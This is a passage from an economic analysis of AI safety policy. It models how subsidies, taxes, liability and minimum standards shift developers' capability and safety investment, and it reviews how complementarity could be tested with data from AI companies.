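| 3 | 1 | −1.67 | −0.33 | −2.33 | +1.67 |

When safety work is very effective and complements capability, the developer does so much of it that a stronger system becomes worth building. When capability is the main source of danger, the developer shrinks its system so much that the system needs less protection.

Risk falls in all six cases, and it can never rise. If damages increase from L to L′ and the developer's risk changes from ρ₀ to ρ₁, the revealed-preference argument used earlier for subsidies gives

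(L′ − L)(ρ₁ − ρ₀) ≤ 0.

The argument holds whether c and s are complements or substitutes. When they are complements, every other policy considered here has an uncertain effect on risk.

This certainty depends on three assumptions. The developer must estimate its risk correctly. It must be able to pay the damages, since a company with $50 billion in assets loses the same amount whether it owes $50 billion or $500 billion. And damages per accident must not depend on what the developer builds. If they grow with capability, the developer might choose a weaker system that fails more often but does less harm each time.

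### Liability changes the cross-effect

Liability also adds −L·ρ_cs to the cross-effect, where ρ_cs is how much one more unit of safety changes the danger from one more unit of capability. If safety reduces this danger, ρ_cs is negative and liability makes capability and safety more complementary. In that case, extra capability raises the developer's expected accident payments by less when it has invested more in safety.

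This is usually the case, but not always. In the one-laboratory model, where the chance of survival with capability c and safety s is e^(−c/s), more safety lowers the marginal danger of capability only while c is below s. When c is above s, a catastrophe is already more likely than not, and a little more safety raises the marginal danger of capability because the laboratory has a better chance of survival to lose.

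Companies A and B show both effects of liability. Suppose the risk of an accident is proportional to c/s and is 5 per cent when capability and safety are both low. Each company must pay $200 million if it has an accident. The table gives payoffs in millions of dollars, after subtracting expected damages.

| Capability and safety | Risk | Company A | Company A with the 25% credit | Company B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
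| Low, low | 5% | **40** | 45 | 38 |
| Low, high | 2.5% | 39 | **49** | **42** |
| High, low | 10% | 28 | 33 | 30 |
| High, high | 5% | 37 | 47 | 34 |

Liability moves Company B from high capability and low safety to low capability and high safety, which cuts its risk from 10 to 2.5 per cent. Extra safety now adds $4 million at either level of capability, so the cross-effect is zero and the two investments are no longer substitutes. Any higher damages would make the cross-effect positive.

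Liability of this size has no effect on Company A by itself. The credit alone leads the company to double both investments, which leaves its risk at 5 per cent. Together, the two policies lead it to choose low capability and high safety, which halves its risk. The credit pays for the extra safety, and liability removes the incentive to use that safety to support a stronger system.

Under negligence, by contrast, a developer that takes enough care does not pay for the remaining harm. If courts consider $40 million of safety spending sufficient, Company A gets $47 million from high capability with high safety, compared with $40 million from its original choice. It therefore doubles both investments, and its risk stays at 5 per cent. In this example, negligence has the same effect as a minimum safety standard. Strict liability can also be easier to enforce, because no-fault rules leave companies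 less room to escape liability through legal argument. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) makes this point and reports that insurers have occasionally helped companies escape liability in this way.

### Models and evidence from other products

Lin and Zhang (2019), in *Product Liability, Multidimensional R&D and Innovation*, study a firm that chooses how novel and how safe to make a product. In their main model, the firm pays a fixed amount if the product proves unsafe, and novelty does not affect the chance of that. Liability therefore acts like a safety subsidy. Safety always rises, and novelty rises if the cross-effect is positive. In their simplest version, the cross-effect is

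δ/2 − σ.

Here δ is the buyer's uncompensated loss from an unsafe product, and σ is how much each unit of safety adds to the cost of making the product more novel. A safer product attracts more buyers, so the firm earns more from novelty. If δ is 0.7, novelty and safety are complements as long as σ is below 0.35.

Damages more often grow with sales, a case covered in an appendix to the published version, *Product liability, multidimensional R&D and innovation* (Lin and Zhang, 2022). If the firm pays l for each unsafe unit it sells, the cross-effect becomes (δ + l)/2 − σ, so stronger liability makes novelty and safety more complementary. With δ = 0.7 and σ = 0.5, they are substitutes when l is below 0.3 and complements when it is above 0.3. Liability also discourages novelty directly, because a more novel product sells more units and leads to more claims. Lin and Zhang prove that stronger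 liability raises safety and reduces novelty if safety makes novelty much more expensive and the cost of safety itself rises steeply enough. They do not establish the signs of these effects in other cases.

Liability can reduce safety per unit by shrinking the market. In Tsoy's model, making the provider liable raises the cost of avoidable accidents, which encourages safety training, but it may add costs that no training can avoid. Suppose no customer would pay more than $1, unavoidable costs are 50 cents per unit, and avoidable accidents cost 1 cent per unit before any extra training. New liability raises the cost of avoidable accidents by half a cent. If it also raises unavoidable costs by 5 cents, the firms' target for safety data rises by 16 per cent when η is 1. If it raises them by 20 cents, the target falls by 5 per cent, although the number of accidents still falls because the firms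 sell much less. Dividing existing liability differently between the provider and the firms changes only the provider's fees.

Evidence from medical devices matches the direct incentives that liability creates. Galasso and Luo (2024), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, found that lawsuits reduced the number of new products in the affected category and appeared to make firms develop safer ones. Neither new products in other categories nor patenting declined. Liability would produce this result if capability and safety investment were substitutes, but the result is also compatible with no interaction between them or with mild complementarity.

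Viscusi and Moore (1993), in *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation*, found a different pattern among manufacturers. Low to moderate liability costs increased product innovation, but very high costs reduced it. At the sample average, liability raised research intensity by 15 per cent. If liability directly discourages new products, this increase suggests that novelty and safety are complements. But some of the extra research may have been safety work, so the figure does not separate the two investments.

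Liability can also affect companies that do not bear it. *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2022) examines a sudden rise in liability risk for US suppliers of polymers used in medical implants. Innovation in the implants fell sharply, while polymer patenting did not change significantly. Liability for suppliers of chips or AI models could similarly discourage innovation by developers that depend on those suppliers.

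### Effects by policy

The table applies when the developer stays in the market, the standard binds, and safety work itself lowers risk. "Rises" and "falls" include the case of no change. The cross-effect refers to the developer's whole payoff, including any liability.

| Policy | Complements: c | Complements: s | Complements: risk | Substitutes: c | Substitutes: s | Substitutes: risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
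| Safety subsidy | rises | rises | uncertain | falls | rises | falls |
| Capability tax | falls | falls | uncertain | falls | rises | falls |
| Cheaper compute for both | rises | rises | uncertain | uncertain, but rises if s falls | uncertain, but rises if c falls | uncertain |
| Minimum safety standard | rises | rises | uncertain | falls | rises | falls |
| Strict liability | uncertain | uncertain | falls | falls | rises | falls |

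## Three or more interacting choices, and rivals

Most of the calculations so far assume that each developer chooses only capability and safety. Real developers make more decisions. A company may run RLHF alongside safety research that customers never notice, and it also watches its rivals. Once three choices interact, even knowing the sign of every cross-effect may not be enough to predict what a policy does.

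### Measuring safety in reverse

Two substitutes become complements if we measure one of them in reverse, as in the earlier example of labour and *minus* capital. For Company B, let u = 40 − s be the safety spending it leaves out, in millions of dollars. Leaving out $20 million of safety work gains the company $6 million with a strong model and only $1 million with a weak one, so c and u are complements. The 25 per cent credit makes leaving out safety work less attractive, so by Topkis's theorem neither c nor u will rise, and in the example both fell.

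Counting safety backwards also changes which feasible sets are sublattices. A cap of $220 million on total spending does not define a sublattice in c and s, but in c and u it becomes c ≤ 180 + u, which does. A release rule such as c ≤ κs + b defines a sublattice in c and s but not in c and u. This explains why, in the earlier calculations for substitutes, a safety subsidy lowered capability under a fixed pool of compute but raised it under a binding release rule.

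Vives and Vravosinos (2024), in *Strategic complementarity in games*, treat the ordering of choices as the researcher's decision, but warn that a researcher who could pick the order after seeing the outcome could make most games look like games of complements, which would predict very little. The order therefore has to come from the payoffs. Describing the choices differently sometimes helps more than reversing their order. Milgrom and Roberts (1990), in *Rationalizability, Learning, and Equilibrium in Games with Strategic Complementarities*, model an arms race over several periods that is supermodular if countries choose their stock of arms in each period, but not if they choose how much to add.

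### The loop rule

Three or more choices can be represented as a graph in which each point is a choice and each link joins two choices that interact. A link is positive if the choices are complements and negative if they are substitutes. Reversing one choice flips the sign of every link attached to it, so reversing both choices on a link leaves its sign unchanged. Neary (2026) proves this in *When are complements and substitutes dual?* for games in which each player has one choice, and the same algebra applies to several choices within one developer's payoff.

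The rule is that some set of reversals makes the payoff supermodular if and only if every loop of links contains an even number of negative ones. (This assumes that each cross-effect keeps the same sign at all levels of investment.)

The proof for a triangle uses the product of its three links, each written as +1 or −1. Reversing a choice flips the signs of two links, so the product stays the same. A supermodular payoff has three positive links and a product of +1. A triangle with one or three negative links has a product of −1, so no reversal can make it supermodular. If two links are negative, reversing the choice where they meet makes all three positive.

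Longer loops work the same way, because reversing a choice flips both of its links in the loop. To find which choices to reverse, we can sort them into two groups, starting with capability in the first. Choices with a positive link to capability join it, and those with a negative link go in the second group. We then repeat this from each new member, putting positively linked choices in its group and negatively linked ones in the other. If every loop has an even number of negative links, no choice ends up in both groups, and reversing every choice in the second group makes all the links positive.

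Mathematicians call such diagrams *signed graphs*. According to Schaefer and Zaslavsky (2019), Harary introduced them to work with Cartwright on a problem in social psychology. If the links are friendships and enmities, a diagram that passes the test splits into two camps, and people are enemies only if they belong to different camps and friends only if they belong to the same one. Vanelli, Arditti and colleagues (2025), in *On Signed Network Games with Binary Actions*, call such a diagram *structurally balanced* and use the same kind of reversal to turn a balanced game into a supermodular one.

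When a developer's payoff is balanced and its feasible set allows each choice to vary separately, a subsidy on one choice never lowers any choice in the same camp and never raises any choice in the other. A policy that directly rewards choices in both camps can still have ambiguous effects, as cheaper compute can when there are only two choices and they are substitutes.

A payoff with two choices always passes the test, since two choices form no loop. If every pair interacted and a coin toss decided each sign, half of all payoffs with three choices would pass, but only one in eight with four choices and one in 64 with five. Real signs are not random, but a regulator who lists many kinds of safety work should expect some odd loops.

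A budget shared among three activities raises a similar problem. The set of allocations satisfying c + a + s ≤ B is not a sublattice, whichever variables we reverse, because at least two of the three are always ordered in the same direction and compete for the same money.

### RLHF as a third activity

Let a be spending on RLHF, and let s now cover only safety work that doesn't benefit capability. Suppose all three activities need the same researchers, who become more expensive as the developer hires more of them. This makes every pair of activities substitutes. But RLHF may also make capability work more productive, which weakens the substitution between a and c but doesn't necessarily eliminate it.

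A quadratic payoff captures this. Each activity has an own curvature of −2, the cross-effects of s with c and with a are both −1, and the cross-effect of c with a is −k, where k is between 0 and 1. All three links are negative, so the loop is odd. If the government pays one unit of subsidy for each unit of RLHF, the changes in the three investments, written dc, da and ds, must satisfy

2·dc + k·da + ds = 0

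k·dc + 2·da + ds = 1

dc + da + 2·ds = 0.

The solution for capability is

dc = (1 − 2k) / (4 + 2k − 2k²).

Capability rises by 0.14 if k is 0.2 and falls by 0.14 if k is 0.8, although every cross-effect has the same sign in both cases. The table also gives the effects of other policies.

| Policy (one unit) | k = 0.2: c | k = 0.2: a | k = 0.2: s | k = 0.8: c | k = 0.8: a | k = 0.8: s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
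| Subsidy on RLHF | +0.14 | +0.69 | −0.42 | −0.14 | +0.69 | −0.28 |
| Subsidy on other safety work | −0.42 | −0.42 | +0.92 | −0.28 | −0.28 | +0.78 |
| Equal subsidy on both | −0.28 | +0.28 | +0.50 | −0.42 | +0.42 | +0.50 |
| Tax on capability | −0.69 | −0.14 | +0.42 | −0.69 | +0.14 | +0.28 |

The subsidy on RLHF affects capability in two ways. An extra unit of RLHF directly lowers the return to capability by k. It also leads the developer to drop half a unit of other safety work, which frees researchers and raises the return to capability by 0.5. If k is below 0.5, the indirect effect is larger, so RLHF and capability behave as complements once the developer has adjusted its other safety work, even though they are substitutes when that work stays fixed.

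Other safety work falls in both cases, because its direct conflict with RLHF outweighs the indirect effect through capability. Total spending on a and s still rises. A regulator who saw only that total would think the subsidy had worked, even though the research with no commercial benefit had shrunk.

Whether the subsidy on RLHF lowers risk depends on how much risk RLHF itself removes. Suppose a unit of capability adds as much risk as a unit of s removes. When k is 0.2, the subsidy lowers risk only if a unit of RLHF removes more than 80 per cent as much risk as a unit of s. When k is 0.8, the threshold falls to 20 per cent.

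Contrary to the sceptical argument, the spillover alone doesn't make the effects in this example ambiguous. If RLHF helps capability work so much that the two become complements, only two negative links remain, so the loop is even and the effects have definite signs. With k = −0.5, for instance, one unit of subsidy on RLHF raises capability by 0.8 and lowers other safety work by 1. A regulator may not like these directions, but they are certain for any negative k that leaves the developer with a well-behaved maximum. The effects are also definite if RLHF and capability do not interact, because the remaining links no longer form a loop.

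Even when a loop is odd, and the loop rule therefore can't give a prediction from signs alone, knowing where the signs come from can sometimes resolve the ambiguity. If the three activities interact only by competing for the same researchers, k is 1, and a subsidy on RLHF lowers both of the others by 0.25. In general, when activities with diminishing returns affect one another only through the cost of their total, subsidizing one draws resources from all the others.

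### Paying for what a regulator can measure

An equal subsidy on RLHF and other safety work avoids the problem in the example, because it raises both and lowers capability at either value of k. But a government can only pay for work it can identify, and it is easier to count human comparisons or test how often a model refuses dangerous requests than to judge whether a research programme has made future systems safer.

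This difficulty also arises in employment contracts. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, begin with a dispute over paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of the basic skills tested. In 1989, a teacher in South Carolina was caught giving students the answers to a statewide test.

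In the model, a worker divides effort among several tasks at some private cost, and an employer pays for measured results. The worker's responses to pay come from the second derivatives of that cost, in the same way that the three equations above give the developer's responses. Suppose the employer can measure only task 1 and the worker does not mind risk. The best payment per unit of task 1 is then

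B₁ − B₂ · C₁₂ / C₂₂.

B₁ and B₂ are what one more unit of each task is worth to the employer. C₂₂ is how fast the marginal cost of task 2 rises with effort on task 2, and C₁₂ is how fast it rises with effort on task 1. The employer therefore loses C₁₂/C₂₂ units of task 2 for each unit of task 1 it gains. If both tasks are worth 1, C₂₂ is 2 and C₁₂ is 1, the best payment for task 1 is 0.5. If the tasks are complements, with C₁₂ at −1, the best payment is 1.5. If task 2 is worth 3 and the tasks are substitutes, with C₁₂ at 1 again, the best payment is −0.5, so the employer should penalize task 1, the measured task, even though it is useful.

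The same reasoning gives a tax or subsidy rate for RLHF in the three-activity example. Suppose that, apart from any effect on the developer's own payoff, a unit of other safety work is worth $1 million to the public, a unit of RLHF is worth $0.5 million, and a unit of capability does $1 million of harm. If the government can tax or subsidize only RLHF, the best policy is a tax of $0.3 million per unit when k is 0.2 and a subsidy of $0.3 million per unit when k is 0.8.

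Holmstrom and Milgrom also describe a case in which any reward for the measured task does harm. A homeowner can check whether a builder finishes on time but cannot measure courtesy or attention to detail, and the job is worthless without them. The builder will do a certain amount of work for a fixed fee and does not care how that effort is divided between these tasks. Even a small bonus for speed would draw all the effort to speed, so the homeowner should offer none. This result depends on effort moving freely between tasks. An AI developer also does some safety work for its own reasons, but it probably cannot move interpretability researchers to RLHF as easily. In the example above, the subsidy displaces other safety work only gradually.

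An employer who cannot reward a task directly can make the competing tasks less attractive. Holmstrom and Milgrom use this to explain why firms restrict what employees on fixed pay do on the side. For the developer, a tax on capability has a similar effect, raising other safety work by 0.42 or 0.28 without anyone having to measure that work. Holmstrom and Milgrom also propose giving the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another. A government could similarly fund the less measurable safety research outside the companies, as the UK's Alignment Project partly does. The two kinds of work would no longer compete for the same budget, though they might still compete for the same few researchers.

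### The own-choice condition in games

A developer's rivals respond to its choices, and their responses affect its own. The standard tool for such cases is the *supermodular game*. In the definition that Milgrom and Roberts give, apart from technical conditions on continuity and the sets of options, every player's payoff must satisfy two requirements:

- With the rivals' choices held fixed, it is supermodular in the player's own choices.
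- It has increasing differences between the player's choices and the rivals' choices.

The first requirement is the own-choice condition, which Vives (2007), in *Games of Strategic Complementarities*, calls supermodularity in own strategies. For a developer that chooses c and s, it means that the cross-effect is zero or positive. Single-choice models, such as the 2016 race model, meet this requirement automatically, so they cannot show that it might fail. The second requirement is strategic complementarity, which discussions of AI races tend to concentrate on.

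If both requirements hold, and a policy does not lower any player's return to raising any choice, then the highest and lowest equilibria cannot fall. (An equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only its own choices.) Other equilibria may lie between these two. Vives and Vravosinos add that if the players start from any equilibrium and keep responding to one another after such a policy, they end up at an equilibrium at least as high as the one they started from.

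The own-choice condition is sufficient for this result but not always necessary. Vives and Vravosinos cite a standard model of firms that each sell several products, in which a firm's profit is not supermodular in its own prices. Each firm still raises its prices when its rivals raise theirs, and there is only one equilibrium. These results depend on the specific form of the payoffs and can't be inferred from the signs of the interactions alone, as with three activities that compete for a common resource.

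Odd loops can also create a problem for rivals that a single developer does not face. A developer with a finite list of options always has a best one, whatever the signs of its cross-effects. But if three firms stand in a circle, each with two options, and each wants to do the opposite of the firm before it, at least one will always want to switch. Neary proves that a network of players whose choices are all substitutes can lack an outcome where no player wants to switch whenever it contains an odd loop. Two players cannot form such a loop, and measuring one player's choice in reverse turns their substitutes into complements. Milgrom and Roberts note that this works for two firms that compete by choosing how much to produce.

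### How a subsidy to one developer reaches its rival

Suppose the government subsidizes safety at developer A, and developer B chooses only its capability. In a race, A's capability may spur B to build more. A's safety can also encourage B to build more if a disaster would affect both developers, because B then collects its prize only if A does not cause a disaster. Let b be how much a unit of A's capability raises B's return to capability, and e how much a unit of A's safety raises that return.

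If A's own choices are substitutes, the loop that joins A's capability, A's safety and B's capability has one negative link. In the earlier two-choice example with a cross-effect of −1, one unit of safety subsidy changed capability by −1/3 and safety by +2/3. With an own curvature of −2, B's capability moves by half of the change in its marginal return:

½ · (−b/3 + 2e/3).

With b = 1, this is −1/12 if e is 0.25 and +1/12 if e is 0.75. A slows down, which puts less pressure on B, but A also becomes safer, which makes the prize more worth pursuing. B's response depends on which effect is larger. If A's own choices are complements, A's capability rises by 1/3 instead, and both effects raise B's capability.

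The calculation leaves out A's reaction to B. If an extra unit of B's capability raises A's return to capability by 1, the changes in B's capability become about −0.12 and +0.11. This feedback changes the size of B's response but not its direction, as long as the two developers' reactions to each other converge.

Jensen and colleagues do not calculate the links b and e, but the payoff in their race model gives some idea of whether they are positive. If there are two developers, A and B, and performance has no direct effect on safety, B's return to capability is proportional to the chance that A causes no disaster, multiplied by q(1 − q), where q is B's chance of winning. Greater safety at A therefore always raises B's return to capability. If A starts with a 90 per cent chance of causing no disaster, raising the odds of that outcome by 10 per cent raises B's return by about 0.9 per cent.

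The effect of A's capability on B's return to capability depends on who is ahead. If B has a 60 per cent chance of winning and A's performance improves by 10 per cent, B's return rises by 1.7 per cent, because the race has become closer. If B has only a 40 per cent chance, its return falls by 2.1 per cent, because catching up has become harder. This makes b negative, which changes the number of negative links in the loop.

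| A's own choices | Effect of A's capability on B | Negative links | Change in B's capability, e = 0.25 | Change in B's capability, e = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substitutes | Spurs it on (b = 1) | 1 | −0.08 | +0.08 |
| Complements | Spurs it on (b = 1) | 0 | +0.25 | +0.42 |
| Substitutes | Discourages it (b = −1) | 2 | +0.25 | +0.42 |
| Complements | Discourages it (b = −1) | 1 | −0.08 | +0.08 |

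If a leader's safety and capability investments are substitutes, a safety subsidy makes the leader safer but less capable, which leads the trailing developer to build more. More of the danger then comes from the rival. The leader's own capability may also become harder to predict, because the leader gains from building more when the race is closer, while the trailing firm builds less when the leader pulls ahead. Vanelli and colleagues allow for links like this, where one player wants to match the other's changes and the other wants to do the opposite. Reversing the sign of either choice cannot make such a link positive in both directions, so it complicates prediction even without a third choice.

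Jensen and colleagues also studied what happens when only one of two developers gets cheaper compute. In a typical case, a small discount made a disaster more likely unless performance did little harm to safety. If developers stood to lose something from a disaster, a very large discount made one almost impossible, because the favoured developer no longer had serious competition and could spend heavily on safety.

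They also asked which developer to subsidise. When better performance makes safety much harder to achieve, subsidising the more productive developer does more for safety, because helping the weaker one would narrow the gap and encourage both to cut corners. When better performance does little harm to safety, or helps it, subsidising the weaker developer does more. If one developer thinks safety is much more expensive to achieve than its rival thinks it is, subsidising that developer usually improves safety. But if their estimates differ only slightly, the subsidy often makes a disaster more likely.

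## Testing for complementarity inside real AI companies

How a safety policy affects capability investment depends largely on the sign of the cross-effect. No published study appears to have estimated that sign inside an AI company, but economists have long tried to estimate it for other pairs of practices, such as a firm's own research and the technology it buys from others. An *adoption test* checks whether companies that do more of one practice also do more of the other. A *performance test* compares companies that use both practices, only one, or neither, and calculates a difference of differences, as in the tables for Companies A and B. A *shock test* uses an event that directly affects only one practice to check whether the other changes too.

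### Research and technology purchases in Belgium

*In Search of Complementarity in the Innovation Strategy* (Cassiman and Veugelers, working paper 2004, journal article 2006) applied all three tests to 1993 survey data on 269 Belgian manufacturers that had recently tried to introduce new products or processes. Some did their own research, and some acquired technology by licensing it, commissioning research, taking over another company or hiring away its skilled staff. The table gives the average share of 1992 sales that came from products the firms had introduced or substantially improved since 1990.

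| | Buys no technology | Buys technology | Change from buying |
|---|---|---|---|
| No research of its own | 14.9% (16 firms) | 9.7% (16 firms) | −5.2 points |
| Own research | 13.5% (59 firms) | 20.5% (178 firms) | +7.0 points |

The difference of differences is 12.2 points, which suggests that the practices are complements. It was 12.8 points after Cassiman and Veugelers controlled for industry, firm size, exports, innovation spending and obstacles to innovation. The p-value was 0.018, so if the practices did not interact, a result this strong would occur by chance less than 2 per cent of the time.

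The adoption test gave weaker support. If firms had made the two decisions independently, about 64 per cent would have done both, and 66 per cent did. The correlation between the two decisions was 0.18, and it disappeared after controlling for other differences between firms, such as how much they relied on basic research.

Cassiman and Veugelers ran a shock test using differences in how well firms could protect inventions through secrecy, complexity or a head start. They assumed that better protection directly increases the profit only from a firm's own research. Firms with better protection did more research and bought more technology, as expected if the two are complements. But the assumption could be wrong, since a firm that keeps secrets well might also profit more from technology it has bought.

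A further check did not confirm the performance result. To remove the influence of unobserved differences between firms, Cassiman and Veugelers replaced each firm's actual practices with practices predicted from its characteristics. The difference of differences was then about +4 points with one prediction method and −18 with another, and neither was statistically distinguishable from zero. The predictions were poor, classifying only 61 and 56 per cent of firms correctly, so the check may have failed to confirm the result because it had too little information. Cassiman and Veugelers describe their evidence as consistent with complementarity but not conclusive.

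### How good management can disguise substitutes

The check was necessary because companies choose their own practices, and a company that benefits unusually from one may also benefit unusually from another. In a hypothetical example, ten companies can each run a capability programme, a safety programme, both or neither. At every company, running both adds $2 million less to profit than the sum of what each would add alone, so the programmes are substitutes. The companies differ in management quality, which an outside economist cannot observe. Each earns $10 million without either programme.

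| Companies | Capability alone adds | Safety alone adds | Both add | Best choice | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four badly managed | −1 | −1 | −4 | Neither | 10 |
| One good only at capability | +1 | −1 | −2 | Capability | 11 |
| One good only at safety | −1 | +1 | −2 | Safety | 11 |
| Four well managed | +5 | +5 | +8 | Both | 18 |

An adoption test and a performance test both wrongly indicate that the two programmes are complements. Eight of the ten companies run both programmes or neither, so adoption of one has a correlation of 0.6 with adoption of the other. In the performance test, safety seems to add $1 million without a capability programme and $7 million with one, a difference of +$6 million, but the true difference is −$2 million.

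Now suppose the government pays $3 million to any company with a safety programme. The four badly managed companies each start one. The company that was good only at capability replaces its capability programme with a safety programme, and the other five companies change nothing. The number of capability programmes falls from five to four, which correctly indicates that capability and safety programmes are substitutes. If investors' money lets a successful company expand everything at once, abundant funding could mislead an economist in the same way that good management does here.

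*An Empirical Framework for Testing Theories About Complimentarity in Organizational Design* (Athey and Stern, 1998) shows that unobserved returns to each practice can bias several common tests in the same way, so agreement among them may be weak evidence. The direction of the bias depends on whether the practices are complements and on how their unobserved returns are correlated. For example, if companies that are good at capability tend to be bad at safety, complements may look like substitutes. Athey and Stern propose estimating performance and the demand for each practice together, using outside variables unrelated to the unobserved returns.

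The bias can be large enough to reverse the sign in real data. Gentzkow (2006), in *Valuing New Goods in a Model with Complementarities*, used a survey of 16,179 adults in the Washington area about the newspapers they read in print and online. The print and online editions of the *Washington Post* looked like strong complements, and a model that ignored unobserved tastes implied that the website added $10.5 million a year to the print edition's profits. Once Gentzkow accounted for some people liking news more than others, the editions were substitutes, and the print edition lost about 27,000 daily readers and $5.5 million a year in profits because of the website.

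Gentzkow separated taste from complementarity in two ways. First, he used internet access at work, which makes a newspaper's website more convenient but should not directly affect the appeal of the printed paper. Second, he used survey data on what people read over several days. A person for whom the two editions are complements tends to read both on some days and neither on others, while a news enthusiast who treats them as substitutes is more likely to alternate. Repeated observations of one AI company could help an economist allow for lasting differences in management, but not for a sudden inflow of money.

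*Estimating Management Practice Complementarity Between Decentralization and Performance Pay* uses regional differences in how steeply income tax rises with earnings as a shock to performance pay. Steeper taxes make performance pay less attractive but have no obvious direct effect on who makes decisions within a firm. The study finds that performance pay complements delegating decisions to employees, mainly managers.

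If RLHF is a third activity, the tests become more demanding. In *Testing for complementarity and substitutability in the case of multiple practices*, Lokshin, Carree and Belderbos (2007) warn that estimating the interactions pair by pair can give biased results, and propose testing all the required inequalities together. Three yes-or-no practices require six inequalities, because each pair must be tested both with and without the third practice. An economist would also need data on companies with each of the eight possible combinations of practices.

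### What AI companies disclose

The Belgian study had only 16 firms in each of its two smallest groups, and there are even fewer leading AI companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* identifies five laboratories at the frontier of computing power in late 2025: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs, Anthropic and SpaceXAI. All of them do at least some capability and safety work, so an economist couldn't compare companies that do both, one or neither, and would have to compare how much of each they do. Even their total compute is uncertain. Google DeepMind, for example, may have had the equivalent of 1 million to 2.5 million Nvidia H100 chips.

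There is also no agreed line between capability and safety spending. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) counts any work that improves capability as capability work, even if it also improves safety, and acknowledges many borderline cases. Much RLHF would therefore count as capability work, although a company could reasonably record it as safety.

Whether RLHF is counted as safety or capability work can change whether the two kinds of investment look like substitutes or complements. Suppose a company spends $60 million on pure capability work, $10 million on RLHF and $5 million on other safety work. After receiving a safety grant, it spends $58 million, $15 million and $6 million, respectively. If RLHF counts as safety, capability investment has fallen by $2 million and safety investment has risen by $6 million, so they look like substitutes. If RLHF counts as capability,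 capability investment has risen by $3 million and safety investment by $1 million, so they look like complements.

The most direct figure comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026), which includes a measure of how the company allocates compute. Safety work used about 6 per cent of its compute for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). The corresponding share in Gan's scenario is about 9 per cent. Anthropic's figure can serve as a baseline for later measurements, but one week at one company cannot show how capability and safety investment move together. The figure also understates safety work that relies on people. Anthropic cautioned that safety research usually needs less compute than training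 frontier models, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026).

Job advertisements are a better source on changes over time. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* includes a daily archive of openings at Anthropic and OpenAI. A researcher could sort these into safety and capability jobs and see which kind increased after a grant or a new law. However, the archive covers only two companies, and a single advertisement may lead to no hires or several. It is also still unclear from job titles whether RLHF work should count as safety or capability.

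Publications are a weaker guide. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* used an AI model to classify research from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind by title, to estimate how the safety share changed over time. It warns against comparing DeepMind's index of papers with the other companies' blogs, because a company is more selective about what it puts on the front page of its website. Such data can show what a company chooses to publish about safety, but if the company starts keeping capability research secret, the safety share of its publications rises even if its budgets stay the same.

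Safety grades measure companies' practices rather than their spending. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranks Meta fourth, up from sixth, and xAI seventh, down from fourth. Anthropic came first with a C+, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The top companies also have some of the most capable models. This fits complementarity, but money and talent could equally explain both.

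The same index offers apparent evidence that capability and safety investment are substitutes. Its reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development as their models became more powerful. But competition could explain both changes, because a closer race may encourage a company to build faster and promise less, regardless of the cross-effect in its own payoff. Weaker pledges also don't necessarily mean less safety investment, since a company could weaken its promise to pause and hire more safety researchers in the same month.

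Financial data rarely show safety spending separately. Epoch AI divides spending at Anthropic and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, into research compute, other compute, staff and other costs, but cannot isolate staff costs for Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that, by late October 2026, Anthropic had filed the registration document that US companies submit before selling shares to the public. US accounting rules require companies to report total research and development expense, but not the part that goes to safety. An economist can therefore use filings to help account for abundant funding, but not to measure s.

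Rapid growth also makes complementarity harder to test for. According to *Leading AI companies*, Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold each year. If safety's share of research compute fell from 6 to 4 per cent in a year when research compute quadrupled, safety compute would still rise by a factor of about 2.7. Capability and safety compute would both have grown, but mainly because the company had more to spend. At that pace, a policy that cut capability compute by 5 per cent would set it back only about two weeks, which would be hard to detect in annual figures.

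An argument about Anthropic's research speed shows how one input can hide the effect of another. The evaluator METR attributed 80 per cent of a recent acceleration in the company's research to AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, replies that a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more compute, and that allowing for this reduces AI's share to less than half. In one model that Tadepalli uses, progress is proportional to

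(labour)^0.55 · (compute)^0.45.

Doubling effective labour alone then speeds up progress by 46 per cent, while doubling both labour and compute doubles the rate of progress. A researcher who overlooked the extra compute would credit AI with the whole gain. Similarly, a study of safety spending has to separate the effect of that spending from the effects of everything else the company expanded at the same time.

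Better data may come if companies publish audited compute allocations, perhaps every two weeks, as Dean and Larsen propose. At that rate, five companies would provide 130 observations a year. In their illustration, 64 per cent of compute goes to capability research, 4 per cent to research that barely affects capability, and 4 per cent to systems that check for misuse. Dean and Larsen think strong auditing could limit the error to about 6 per cent even if companies tried to cheat. If that means six percentage points of total compute, however, the error could exceed the entire safety research budget in their example. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal data and have them monitor measures such as its compute shares.

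### Events that could reveal the sign

With such data, a researcher could look for events that change one investment directly. The table lists what theory predicts when a developer can adjust each investment freely and nothing else changes.

| Event | Complements | Substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| A grant pays part of each extra dollar of safety work | s rises, c rises | s rises, c falls |
| A law requires more safety work than the company does | s rises, c rises | s rises, c falls |
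| Compute becomes dearer for capability work only | c falls, s falls | c falls, s rises |
| Compute becomes dearer for all uses | c and s both fall | At least one falls, and the other may rise |
| The company adds safety work with resources from outside the capability budget | c later rises | c later falls |

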